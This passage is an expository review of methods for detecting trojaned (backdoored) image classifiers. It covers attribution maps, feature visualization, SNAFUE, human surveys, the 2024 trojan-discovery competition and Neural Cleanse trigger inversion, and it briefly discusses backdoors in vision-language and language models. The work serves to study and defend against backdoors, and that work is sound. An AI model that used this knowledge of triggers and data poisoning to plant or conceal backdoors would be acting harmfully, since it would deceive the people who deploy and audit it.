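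However, the researchers built that expected answer from each method's own map of the background without an animal, so a method could score well by being consistent with itself. When they instead used a plain mask that covered the background evenly, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and VarGrad fell from 0.98 to 0.075.

Both studies also asked people to use the maps. In 2020, 54 participants acted as quality testers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. With plain gradients, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. When the networks had other faults, such as wrong training labels, participants mostly noticed the wrong predictions and paid little attention to the maps. A trojaned network's predictions look fine until the trigger appears, so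 testers would not be able to rely on wrong predictions to spot the problem before then.

In the 2022 study, only some of the 200 participants were warned about possible shortcuts. Participants who saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, gave a flawed network a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been warned. Those who saw no explanation gave it a 4. The maps seem to have made people a little more cautious without leading them to reject the network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

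### Comparing a suspect network's maps with those of clean ones

An inspector who has reference models can check whether the suspect network's maps look unusual without interpreting any single map. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained 12 clean ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting point. They tested 24 abnormal networks, six of them trojaned. The anomaly score was the average distance between the suspect's map and the clean networks' maps, divided by the average distance among the clean networks' maps. A score well above 1 means the suspect's map differs from the clean maps much more than they differ from one another.

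On 50 ordinary images, guided backpropagation detected four of the six trojaned networks, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM three each, and integrated gradients one. A network counted as detected if its average score was higher than that of every clean network. The count depended heavily on the measure of distance between maps. Guided backpropagation detected one network with a second version of the measure and five with a third.

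Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy, and half of the trojans came from poisoning 30 to 50% of the training data, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes.

The results look far better when some of the images contain the trigger. Given 40 ordinary and 40 triggered images, all four attribution methods almost always ranked the triggered ones as more anomalous, with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.94 for every trojaned network. But each map explained the class its own network chose. On a triggered image, the trojaned network chose the target class and the clean ones presumably chose something else, so their maps would probably have differed even if none of them marked the trigger. Comparing the networks' predicted labels would have revealed the same images with much less work.

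### An input with the trigger has to come first

These experiments share a limitation that better maps would not remove. A map divides up the influence of the features in one input, so it cannot mark a trigger that the input doesn't contain. If the trigger is a fork, no attribution method can reveal it to an inspector who has no misclassified picture with a fork in it. Casper's 2024 thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, treats this as a basic shortcoming of all attribution methods. Methods that generate images from scratch don't have this limitation.

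Someone who already has triggered images may not need an attribution map. If every photograph in a folder of images wrongly labelled "bullfrog" has a smiley face on it, the trigger is fairly easy to spot by eye. A map is useful here only if it saves effort compared with looking at the images, and none of the trojan tests described here measured that.

Defenders of attribution can reply that the first triggered input sometimes turns up without a search. A monitoring system may flag an odd input while the model is in use, and somebody then has to work out what was odd about it. A photograph or a long prompt contains many possible causes of a strange output, and a map can narrow them down. The inspector can then remove the marked part to see whether the strange output disappears, or add that part to other inputs to see whether the output returns. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based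 Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, also see a role for attribution in defending against trojans.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) supports this reply for models that handle both images and text. A detector first flagged an input, and attribution was then used to find the part responsible. For Qwen3-VL, attribution ranked the trigger word first in 499 of 500 cases. For BLIP, removing or normalising the marked word cleared the alert in 1,318 of 1,500 cases. The detector for BLIP also flagged about 10% of clean inputs, so an alert alone did not prove there was a trojan, and the follow-up check was necessary.

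Attribution maps work best when the trigger occupies a definite place in the input. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) applied integrated gradients to a language model with the planted trigger word "cf", and the attribution concentrated on that word. When the trigger was the length of the input, the attribution spread over the text around and after the point where the input became long enough to activate the trojan. No single word was responsible, so identifying the trigger required controlled changes to the input.

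Most of the tests on images used convolutional networks. There is less evidence on vision transformers, which split an image into patches that exchange information through attention. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, found an internal direction that represents the trigger, but needed to know the trigger to find it. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (2026) measured attention in models that describe how objects in a scene relate to each other. In one model, planting a trojan raised the share of last-layer attention on the trigger region from 0.17% to 7.7%. In a second model, that share fell slightly in the last layer, and the effect was clearer one layer earlier.

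## Whether synthesised images help people name the trigger

Feature synthesis tools use the network to generate an image that raises a chosen output, and they don't need an input that contains the trigger. If a trojan makes a network output "cicada" when it sees a fork, an image that strongly raises the cicada score may contain something fork-like, but a person still has to recognise the fork. Casper and colleagues tested this with nine synthesis methods and 1,000 people. With the best single method, people identified the right trigger 47% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

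### Climbing a score

The simplest kind of feature synthesis is feature visualization. An attribution map uses the gradient of a class score to describe an existing image, while feature visualization uses the same gradient to change the image. It starts from random noise, works out which small change to each pixel would raise the score F_c(x), makes that change, and repeats:

x ← x + η × ∂F_c(x)/∂x

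Here η is the step size. The inspector can replace F_c with the activation of any neuron inside the network. When the target is a class, *Feature Visualization* (2017) recommends using its raw score rather than the probability that the network computes from it. The easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to lower the scores of all the other classes, and the resulting image may show little of the class the inspector asked about.

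Without further constraints, this procedure produces fine-grained noise that excites the network and means nothing to a person. Such images are close relatives of adversarial examples. Practitioners therefore maximise something more like

average over T of F_c(T(x)) − λR(x)

where T is a small random shift, rotation or change of scale, R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common penalty is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of ten pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 has a total variation of 9, while a row that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore removes speckle, though it also discourages genuine edges. The random transformations help because a fragile pattern loses its effect when it moves by a few pixels, whereas a fork is still a fork.

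### How the choice of representation limits the picture

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains that an optimiser can adjust any stored representation of an image, not just its pixels, as long as gradients can flow from the image back to the stored numbers. The choice of representation acts as a prior, an assumption about which images are likely.

A Fourier representation stores the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves, and the optimiser adjusts the strength of each wave. It can still produce any image, but each step changes the picture differently than adjusting pixels directly would, so the search tends to end at a different image. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is more restrictive. It is a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns a colour, and the optimiser adjusts its weights. Neighbouring pixels tend to get similar colours, and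 *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis* (Tesfaldet et al., 2019) describes the resulting images as overly smooth.

The strongest prior comes from an image generator, a network trained on photographs to turn a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The optimiser changes numbers inside the generator, so the result usually looks like some kind of object. *Feature Visualization* warns that it may then be unclear what came from the inspected network and what came from the prior. A fork could appear because the inspected network responds to forks or because the generator draws metallic things as cutlery.

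### Eight ways of synthesising a trigger

Casper and colleagues specified the target class when running each method. For trojans that work only on one source class, they also gave pictures of that class to the methods that need a background photograph. Each method produced 100 images, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective.

TABOR, by Guo and co-workers, is a trigger inversion method that penalises large changes to an image. It had previously recovered triggers of a few pixels but had trouble with larger ones. Casper and colleagues reproduced the results on small triggers, then adjusted the settings for ImageNet. For style trojans, they let TABOR alter the whole image.

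Four methods are forms of feature visualization. Two maximise the target class's output neuron, one with a Fourier representation and one with a CPPN. The other two use the same representations but maximise neurons in the layer just before the output. The researchers chose these neurons by running validation photographs through the network, doubling the activation of one neuron at a time, and selecting the ten whose doubling raised the target class's score most on average.

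An adversarial patch starts as random pixels pasted into photographs. An optimiser then changes the patch until the network outputs the target class regardless of the patch's position or the background. Robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) work the same way, except that an image generator draws the patch. The original version, RFLA-Perturb, changes the generator's internal activations to produce one patch at a time. Casper and colleagues added RFLA-Gen, which retrains the generator so that an inspector can quickly generate many different patches.

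### SNAFUE, which searches real photographs

The ninth method, also new, is SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings). Synthetic patches are often hard to describe. Even when a patch looks like a striped butterfly, the network may be responding to a hidden pattern in the pixels. SNAFUE therefore uses synthetic patches only as a guide to finding real images with a similar effect. The version that Casper and colleagues describe in detail has five steps.

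1. Create ten synthetic patches for the target class with RFLA-Perturb.
2. Pass them through the inspected network, along with about 265,000 natural images, and record each one's activations in the layer before the output.
3. Weight the synthetic patches' activations so that successful patches count for more and features on which the patches disagree count for less.
4. Select the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of any synthetic patch, leaving out images that the network already places in the target class or ranks close to it.
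5. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs and keep the ten that most raise the network's confidence in the target class.

In the third step, a feature's weight depends on its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its activation across the ten patches divided by the mean. The weight is 1 minus this coefficient, or 0 if the coefficient is above 1. A feature with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a weight of 0.75, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 has a weight of 0. In the fourth step, an image is too close to the target if the target class is among the network's ten most likely classes for it. Without this filter, a search for "cicada" triggers could return photographs of cicadas.

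SNAFUE can show only images in its collection, and it may miss a trigger even when the collection contains it. When Casper and colleagues added the four true patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE placed the right one among its top ten images in only two cases. The filter also lets some near-matches through, such as the African elephants returned by a search for images that make a hippopotamus look like an Indian elephant. In other cases, the ten images shared several features, such as brown animals, noses and blue backgrounds, and it was unclear which one mattered.

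SNAFUE also works on networks without planted trojans. Researchers had previously found nine pairs of ImageNet classes in which pasting a natural image into a photograph of one class makes a network classify it as the other. They had to design each attack by hand, but SNAFUE automatically found working images for all nine pairs. It was much less effective between unrelated classes. In 100 searches for images that would make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one of the 1,000 images it selected worked on at least half of the photographs.

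### The survey

Casper and colleagues ran ten surveys, one for each of nine methods and one that combined the images from all nine. Each survey went to 100 people, and nobody could take more than one. The surveys had one question per trojan, which showed the images made for that trojan and asked which of eight options they resembled. They also included an attention check with an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who failed it.

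The options were pictures for patch and style trojans and words for natural feature trojans. The researchers chose wrong options that resembled the trigger in colour or meaning. When the trigger was a donut, for example, the wrong options were a muffin, a cake, a baguette, a cupcake, a Danish, a pie and a croissant.

The table gives the average percentage of people who picked the right trigger. Each type has four trojans.

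| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, target neuron | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, target neuron | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
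| All nine combined | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The study's best-known figure, 49%, comes from the combined survey. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* set it as the record for contestants to beat in 2024.

The way a method represents images affects whether people can identify the trigger. Two methods visualize the target neuron by trying to excite the same "bullfrog" output, but only 12% of people picked the smiley face from the Fourier images, compared with 97% from the CPPN images. A CPPN draws smooth shapes like those in a smiley face. Methods that use an image generator or real photographs did best on forks, apples, sandwiches and donuts. These results partly reflect how well each method's prior matches the trigger, so the ranking of the methods would probably change with a different set of triggers.

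People found natural-feature triggers the easiest to recognise and style triggers the hardest, even though natural-feature triggers have by far the lowest attack success rates.

### Style triggers and inner neurons

No method reliably helped people recognise the style triggers. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, attribute a similar failure in trigger inversion to existing methods' reliance on the assumption that the trigger is a fixed pattern in the input. Adversarial patches and RFLA rely on a related assumption, because they produce something to paste into one part of a photograph. People may also find styles harder to name than objects.

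People identified a few of the style triggers more often than chance would predict. With TABOR's images, 45% chose jellybeans correctly, and with RFLA-Gen's, 43% chose elephant skin correctly. If 100 people guessed at random among eight options, the standard error would be about 3 points, so TABOR's 45% is nearly ten standard errors above chance. Casper and colleagues do not count it as a success, because TABOR's images essentially looked like noise. They suspect that people who had to choose something picked the option that most resembled the noise, which happened to be the right one. TABOR's 27% on style triggers is the highest in the table, but it is probably very weak evidence of how well TABOR works.

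Only the CPPN results suggest that visualising inner neurons is less effective than visualising the target neuron. People scored 24% with inner neurons and 37% with the target neuron. With a Fourier representation, they scored 12% with either method, so neither was useful. Casper and colleagues suggest that networks usually recognise a feature through a pattern across many neurons, and that visualising neurons individually produces distracting features unrelated to the trigger.

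Two more mundane problems could explain the gap. The optimiser sometimes failed on inner neurons, so some of the images people saw were plain grey. The method of choosing neurons may also have missed the right ones. A neuron that responds only to forks would be at zero on nearly every validation photograph, so doubling its activation would have no effect on those photographs. The survey is therefore better evidence against this way of using inner neurons than against looking inside a network in general.

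### Why combining the methods helped so little

People who saw all the images in the combined survey did best, but their lead over those who saw only RFLA-Perturb's images was just two points and wasn't statistically significant. They did better on six trojans and worse on the other six.

For each of the eight patch and natural-feature trojans, at least one method led 69% or more of its viewers to the right answer. Someone who always knew which method to trust would have scored about 72% across all 12 trojans, although choosing the best method after seeing the results inflates this figure. The combined survey, which showed people the useful images alongside many misleading ones, scored below the best single method on every trojan.

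Inspectors also can't easily predict which method will work. RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen are closely related, yet 98% of people recognised the fork from RFLA-Perturb's images and only 1% did from RFLA-Gen's. For the strawberry, the figures were 10% and 69%. Casper and colleagues conclude that inspectors should build a toolbox of methods rather than look for a single best one. That seems right, but the toolbox would be much more useful if inspectors could tell which methods had failed.

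### Allowing for guesses

Some people in a multiple-choice survey are right by luck. If a share k of people recognise the trigger and everyone else guesses evenly among eight options, the expected score is k + (1 − k) × 0.125. For the combined survey, this gives

k = (0.49 − 0.125)/(1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.42

so about 42% recognised the trigger. The same correction takes RFLA-Perturb from 47% to 39%.

The 42% is a rough estimate because the correction assumes that people who don't recognise the trigger choose at random, and in the survey they often did not. Nobody in the CPPN target-neuron survey picked elephant skin for the elephant-skin trojan. If all 100 people had guessed at random, the probability of this would be about one in 600,000, so the images must have drawn people towards a wrong option. Other images can favour the right option without showing the trigger, as TABOR's apparently did.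 Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a similar effect in a two-option test, where people scored 60% for one network even with nearly uninformative example images.

### Twelve trojans are a small sample

When 100 people answer one question and 49% get it right, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51/100), or 5 percentage points. Casper and colleagues give this as an upper limit for each result. The average over 12 questions has a smaller standard error, about 1 point if each person's answers are independent and at most 3.5 points if the same people tend to do well throughout.

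These figures describe how much the score might change if another 100 people took the same survey. Someone choosing a tool wants to know how it would do on other trojans, which is much less certain. In the combined survey, scores on individual trojans ranged from 4 to 96%. If the 12 trojans were a random sample from a wider population, the standard error of the average would be about 10 points. Planting another 12 trojans would reduce it to about 7 points, but surveying 10,000 people about the same 12 would not reduce it.

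Casper and colleagues did not sample the trojans at random but chose four of each type. If that mix is treated as fixed, the standard error falls to about 5 points, but the average then depends on the mix. Without the style trojans, the combined survey would have scored 70%, and the same images would have seemed much more helpful.

The ranking of the methods is fragile for the same reason. RFLA-Perturb beat the CPPN visualization of the target neuron by ten points overall, but its whole lead came from the sandwich and donut trojans. On the other ten trojans, the CPPN method was one point ahead. Large differences, such as the one between RFLA-Perturb and the Fourier methods, are safer. Colin and colleagues ran into the same problem in their work on how interpretable vision models are. In a pilot, they found that testing more features stabilised a model's overall score more than repeating the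 test on each feature did, and they designed their main study accordingly.

All 12 trojans were also in the same ResNet-50, which the researchers had fine-tuned once, so the survey cannot show how much the results would vary with another network or training run. Each trojan had only one set of seven wrong options, so the results cannot separate the difficulty of the trojan from the difficulty of those options.

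### CLIP as a judge

Surveying 1,000 people is expensive, so Casper and colleagues also gave the questions to CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into lists of numbers, or vectors. CLIP learned from captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between the vector v of a synthesised image and the vector uₖ of each option, then converted the eight similarities into confidences that add up to 1:

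pₖ = exp(a × cos(v, uₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(a × cos(v, uⱼ))

The constant a controls how strongly the confidence concentrates on the most similar option. For most methods, the score was CLIP's confidence in the right option, averaged over the ten images. For the methods that visualize inner neurons, each image shows a different neuron, so the researchers used only the image that CLIP classified most confidently.

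Averaged over the 12 trojans, CLIP's scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 across the nine methods, while people's scores ranged from 12 to 47%. The scales differ slightly, because CLIP's score is an average confidence and the human score is a share of people, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Casper and colleagues concluded that human trials were still the best standard.

CLIP's answers also seem to have depended heavily on the options. Its average confidence in "fork" was at most 0.05 for every method, including RFLA-Perturb, whose images nearly everyone recognised. Its confidence in "sandwich" was at least 0.15 for every method, even for adversarial patches, which only 3% of people matched to a sandwich. CLIP may have scored synthetic images in general as more similar to some words than to others. It also scored each image separately, while people saw all ten together and could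 look for common features.

The researchers also tried to automate the description of images that SNAFUE selects. A captioning model, BLIP, described each of ten images, and ChatGPT then summarised the ten captions. This worked for images of cats and images of children. For a set of black and white objects, the summary mentioned only birds, and for a set of striped objects, ChatGPT found no common theme. The captions named the objects but left out the colours and stripes they shared, so ChatGPT could not identify them.

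### Newer judges

CLIP dates from 2021, and its poor result is weak evidence about today's vision-language models, which can process many images at once and generate text about them. Researchers have since used such models to judge other kinds of explanation. *LatentLens* (2026) used GPT-5 to decide whether short descriptions matched the marked part of an image. On 1,020 cases, GPT-5's agreement with human judges had a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) used no human judges for scoring. A model described a feature from up to five inputs that strongly activated it, and the description was scored on whether it separated new activating inputs from random ones.

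Other automated measures don't need a description. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed an interpretability score for individual units of a vision network, and the score correlates well with human results. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models in place of users in studies of explanations, but treats them as an approximation that can justify a later study with people.

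Human studies remain common, and they have become cheaper. *VITAL* (2025) introduced a new feature visualization method and tested it on 58 people. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduced the estimated cost of a large study of neuron explanations from $108,000 to $720. Colin and colleagues asked participants for short written descriptions instead of a choice among options, and used CLIP only to check how well each description fitted the images. The participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model that ranked near the bottom on actual interpretability. Confidence is therefore a poor substitute for a known answer, which a planted trojan supplies.

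These automated judges assessed explanations of ordinary internal features, so their agreement with people may not carry over to distorted pictures of a planted trigger. A model might also be better than people at recognising triggers. If it could correctly name jellybeans from TABOR's noise, that would show the images contain information about the trigger, but they would still be of no use to a person looking at them. A sensible first step would be to give a current model the original survey and compare its answers with those of the 1,000 people, trojan by trojan. If they agreed closely, researchers could test synthesis methods on hundreds of trojans in many networks, which would help rank the methods far more than recruiting more people for the same 12 trojans.

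## The 2024 competition to make trojans recognisable

After their own nine methods had scored no higher than 49%, Casper and colleagues invited outsiders to try the same trojaned ResNet-50. The contest ran from September 2023 to March 2024 as part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. SaTML also hosted a contest on trojans in language models.

The competition had two tasks. In the first, entrants produced ten images or captions for each of the 12 known trojans, and 100 people used them to pick each trigger from eight options, as in the original survey. The organisers' web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, offered $4,000 for the best entry that led people to pick the correct trigger more than 49% of the time. The second task was to name the triggers of four secret natural-feature trojans by any means. Entrants had one guess per trojan and no list of options,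 and those who guessed a trigger correctly shared $1,000 for that trojan.

In the first task, entrants already knew the triggers, so they could adjust a method until its images resembled them. A high score on that task is therefore limited evidence that a method can discover unknown trojans. The second task was a fairer test of discovery, but it had only four trojans to identify.

### Keeping the target class out of the picture

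An image that strongly activates the "bullfrog" output may show an ordinary frog instead of the planted smiley face. Each of the four entries in the first task included a way to deal with this problem.

Prototype Generation (PG), by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, is feature visualization with few constraints. It adjusts pixels directly, with small random transformations and only a light penalty on speckle. Tagade and Rumbelow kept the constraints weak because stronger ones may produce sensible images of things the network never learned. They also rewarded variety among the images, hoping that some would show the trigger even if others showed the target class, such as frogs. Maximising the class score tended to hide subtle features such as trojans, so they switched to an objective based on cosine similarity. Ordinary features of the target class still dominated many of the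 images, and they acknowledge that PG may be hard to use for finding trojans at scale.

Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD), by Hayden Moore and co-workers at Carnegie Mellon University, has three steps.

1. Optimise a patch until the network outputs the target class, with penalties for speckle, low contrast and any resemblance to the target class.
2. Use a captioning tool based on CLIP to describe the patch in a sentence.
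3. Give the patch and the sentence to a diffusion model, an image generator that can turn a rough picture into a realistic one.

Moore and Shriver's published code takes as input the target class and five typical pictures of it. The first step uses these pictures to measure resemblance. The default patch is 64 by 64 pixels, the same size as the planted patches.

The winning entry was RFLA-Gen2, by Jieun Yun and co-workers at UNIST, a South Korean university. It builds on RFLA-Gen, the earlier method that retrains an image generator to draw patches. Yun's team added a penalty on patches that resemble the target class, then chose the patches from several training runs that made the network most confident in that class.

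For natural-feature triggers, Yun's team also compared the trojaned network's predictions with those of a clean model. They looked for classes that the trojaned network had begun to confuse with the target, and checked whether it assigned the generated patch to one of them. For example, planting a fork trigger for "cicada" might make the network more likely to confuse cicadas with spatulas, because spatulas look like forks. A patch that the network classified as a spatula would then be a promising clue.

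RFLA-Gen2 was the only one of the four entries to set a new record. People using its images picked the right trigger more than 49% of the time.

### TextCAVs, which ranks words

The fourth entry, TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson of the University of Oxford, produces words instead of images. It builds on concept activation vectors (CAVs), which are directions in a network's activations that represent concepts such as "striped". Finding such a direction usually requires a collection of example pictures, but TextCAVs requires only the concept's name.

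CLIP's vector for the word "fork" has no direct meaning in the inspected network. To translate between the two, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, pass photographs through both networks and train a linear map, h, to turn CLIP's vector for each photograph into the inspected network's activations for it. They train a second map, g, to translate in the other direction.

The inspected network cannot process text, so there are no activations for the word "fork" against which to check h. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also train the maps so that translating a text vector with h and back with g returns roughly the original vector. After training, the concept vector for a word c is

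v_c = h(CLIP vector of c)

The next step is to measure how fast the score of class k rises when the activations move slightly in the direction v_c. This is a directional derivative, and in general it depends on the input image. Nicolson used the activations just before the output layer, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the derivative is simply

S(c, k) = w_k · v_c

where w_k is the list of weights leading to class k. Testing another word requires no new images and very little computation.

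The words with the highest S mostly describe the class itself. For "bullfrog" in an ordinary ResNet-50, they include "green frog", "western toad" and "musk turtle". To remove such words automatically, Nicolson computed the same sensitivities for a clean ImageNet model and ranked words by the difference:

D(c, k) = S_trojaned(c, k) − S_clean(c, k)

Suppose the "cicada" score has a sensitivity of 5 to "insect" and 2 to "fork" in the trojaned network, and 5 to "insect" and 0 to "fork" in the clean one. An inspector who looks only at the trojaned network would rank "insect" first. Subtracting the clean network's sensitivities leaves 0 for "insect" and 2 for "fork", so "fork" ranks first.

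A language model generated the initial word list by naming things similar to each ImageNet class. TextCAVs can rank a trigger only if the list includes a word for it, but an inspector can easily add words while working.

### What people recognised in FEUD's images

Reese and colleagues published FEUD's score on every trojan.

| Type | Trigger | FEUD's caption, shortened | People who chose the trigger |
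|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji | Yellow object with a face | 82% |
| Patch | Clownfish | Clownfish in the water | 92% |
| Patch | Green star | Green star-shaped object | 45% |
| Patch | Strawberry | Piece of fruit with a bite taken out | 17% |
| Style | Jaguar | Dog in the grass with a toy | 13% |
| Style | Elephant skin | Plate of food with bananas | 5% |
| Style | Jellybeans | Dog in a basket with a cake | 27% |
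| Style | Wood grain | Birds on a tree branch | 5% |
| Natural feature | Fork | Fork on a plate | 85% |
| Natural feature | Apple | Someone holding a blue and green object | 3% |
| Natural feature | Sandwich | Hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% |
| Natural feature | Donut | Three donuts in a bag | 76% |

FEUD averaged 59% on patch trojans, 63% on natural feature trojans and 12.5% on style trojans. Its average over all 12 trojans was about 45%, which put it in second place but below the record that entrants were trying to beat. TextCAVs came third and PG fourth.

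The average for the style trojans is exactly what guessing would produce, but 27% is too high and 5% too low for pure guessing. As in the original survey, people apparently favoured particular options because of the images, and here the high and low scores happened to cancel out.

Some of FEUD's captions seem to describe the trojan's target instead of its trigger. The target of the jaguar style is the vizsla, a breed of dog, and FEUD described a dog. The target of the elephant-skin style is ice cream, and FEUD described a plate of food. In both cases the first step probably recovered features of the target class despite the penalty against doing so. The diffusion model was then given the wrong caption, which in the jaguar case would tend to make the final picture a more convincing dog. Casper and colleagues considered FEUD's images the most realistic in the competition, but this realism could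 mislead an inspector who doesn't know the trigger.

FEUD scored 85% on the fork trojan and 3% on the apple trojan. Both are ordinary objects planted in the same way, and the apple trojan has a slightly higher attack success rate (ASR). An inspector who had tried FEUD only on the fork would have been far too confident in it.

Casper and colleagues conclude that patch and natural-feature trojans are discoverable, because several methods had succeeded on all of them across the two studies. This is encouraging, but the conclusion again depends on choosing the best method for each trojan after seeing the results. Nearly everyone again failed to identify the style triggers.

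### The four secret triggers

Five teams tried the second task. Hieu Minh Nguyen used SNAFUE, the existing method that searches real photographs, and the others used their methods from the first task. A cross marks a wrong guess.

| Trigger | Target | ASR | RFLA-Gen2 | TextCAVs | FEUD | PG | SNAFUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | Wooden spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon |
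| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | Carrot | Carrot | Basket ✗ | Carrot | Barrel ✗ |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair | White dog ✗ |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | Flowerpot | Potted plant | Potted plant | Christmas tree ✗ | Boxing gloves ✗ |

RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs found all four trojans, FEUD and PG found three each, and SNAFUE found one. These results are more impressive than the survey scores in one respect, because a lucky guess is very unlikely when the answer could be any everyday object. Four of the five teams found even the chair trigger, which works on fewer than one in five images.

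Several of the wrong guesses fit the target. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves often appear near punching bags, so the clean network may well have learned these associations too. SNAFUE may have correctly identified associations in the network, but not the ones the organisers had planted. The marking also involved some judgement, since a flowerpot counted as a potted plant but a Christmas tree did not.

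The two tasks ranked the methods differently. TextCAVs was third in the survey but found every secret trigger, perhaps because the two tasks had different users. Survey participants saw a short list of words, while a researcher who knows the method can test further words and discard implausible ones. SNAFUE had done well on natural-feature triggers in the original survey, but Nguyen, using it without a list of options, named only one of the four secret triggers. Four trojans and one user per method are too few to establish why, though seeing the right answer among eight options must help a good deal.

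### How much help the entrants had

RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs were the only two methods that found all four secret triggers, and the only two that used a clean model. Comparing the trojaned model with a clean one may explain their success, since it gave them a way to separate planted associations from ordinary ones. But the methods differed in many other ways, and the competition report has no results for either method without the clean model. PG found three of the four triggers without a clean model, so the comparison was evidently not essential for every trigger.

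A later experiment by Nicolson and colleagues gives a better idea of what a reference model adds. They trained a network to diagnose conditions from chest X-rays, after removing from the training data every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. They used TextCAVs to rank 5,000 sentences from clinical reports by their influence on the collapsed-lung output. Of the top 50 sentences, 44 mentioned support devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full data. An inspector would probably have noticed the 44 sentences without a comparison, but the second network showed that some reliance on devices was normal. If the bias had been weaker, an inspector might have needed the comparison to detect it.

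Evidence from language models also suggests that a clean starting point matters. Raffaello Fornasiere and co-workers studied activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles did much worse without a safe base model, according to MINT's research digest *Alignment and Control* (2026).

Whether an inspector has a suitable clean model depends on where the suspect network came from. If someone fine-tuned a well-known public network, the inspector can often download the original, but can't be sure that it is clean. A company that trains a network from scratch on private data may have no clean model to compare it with. The competition was a favourable case because clean ImageNet networks are easy to obtain, and Casper and colleagues had briefly fine-tuned one to make the trojaned network.

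All the entrants also knew which 16 of the network's 1,000 classes were targets, which is a larger advantage. Without that knowledge, a user of FEUD or RFLA-Gen2 would have to generate and look through images for all 1,000 classes, and most of the images would show ordinary features of clean classes. The survey cannot measure how often people would see a trigger where none exists, because every question was about a real trojan.

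TextCAVs would lose less, because once the maps are trained, a computer can quickly do the five million small calculations needed to check 5,000 words against 1,000 classes. The inspector could then examine the classes that differ most from the clean model. But fine-tuning changes many associations slightly, so some of the largest differences might be unrelated to a trojan. The competition did not test this kind of search.

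Entrants in the second task had the additional hint that all four secret triggers were natural features. This ruled out the style triggers, which no method could reliably reveal, and favoured TextCAVs, because most everyday objects have short names. Auditors also had hints in the auditing games of *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), where methods based on adversarial attacks gave the right answer every time on convolutional networks.

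No later method appears to have a published score on the same 12 trojans, although work on the competition's ideas has continued. The winning team turned to the unsolved style triggers, combining an image generator with style transfer in *Style Trigger Visualization via GAN and Style Transfer Networks for Robust AI* (Yun, Jung and colleagues, 2024). *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, as FEUD does, but to search for the trigger itself. Comparing such methods with the 2024 entries would require another survey of paid participants and new secret trojans, since the organisers have published the answers to the first four.

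## Reconstructing a trigger by optimisation

All entrants in the 2024 competition knew which classes were targets. An inspector who doesn't know the target can use trigger inversion to search for a trigger for each class in turn, then check whether one class needs a far smaller change than the others.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach for image classifiers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* calls it the first method to reconstruct triggers. Researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which describes a new attack on vision models.

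### Searching for the smallest mask

Suppose a smiley face that covers 8% of a picture makes a network output "bullfrog", whatever else the picture shows. Then changing 8% of any picture is enough to get "bullfrog". Getting "ladle" from every picture would normally take a much larger change, because the network has no such trigger for "ladle".

To measure the size of the change for a class y, Neural Cleanse adjusts a mask m and a pattern t to minimise

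average over x of L(f(x′), y) + λ|m|, where x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

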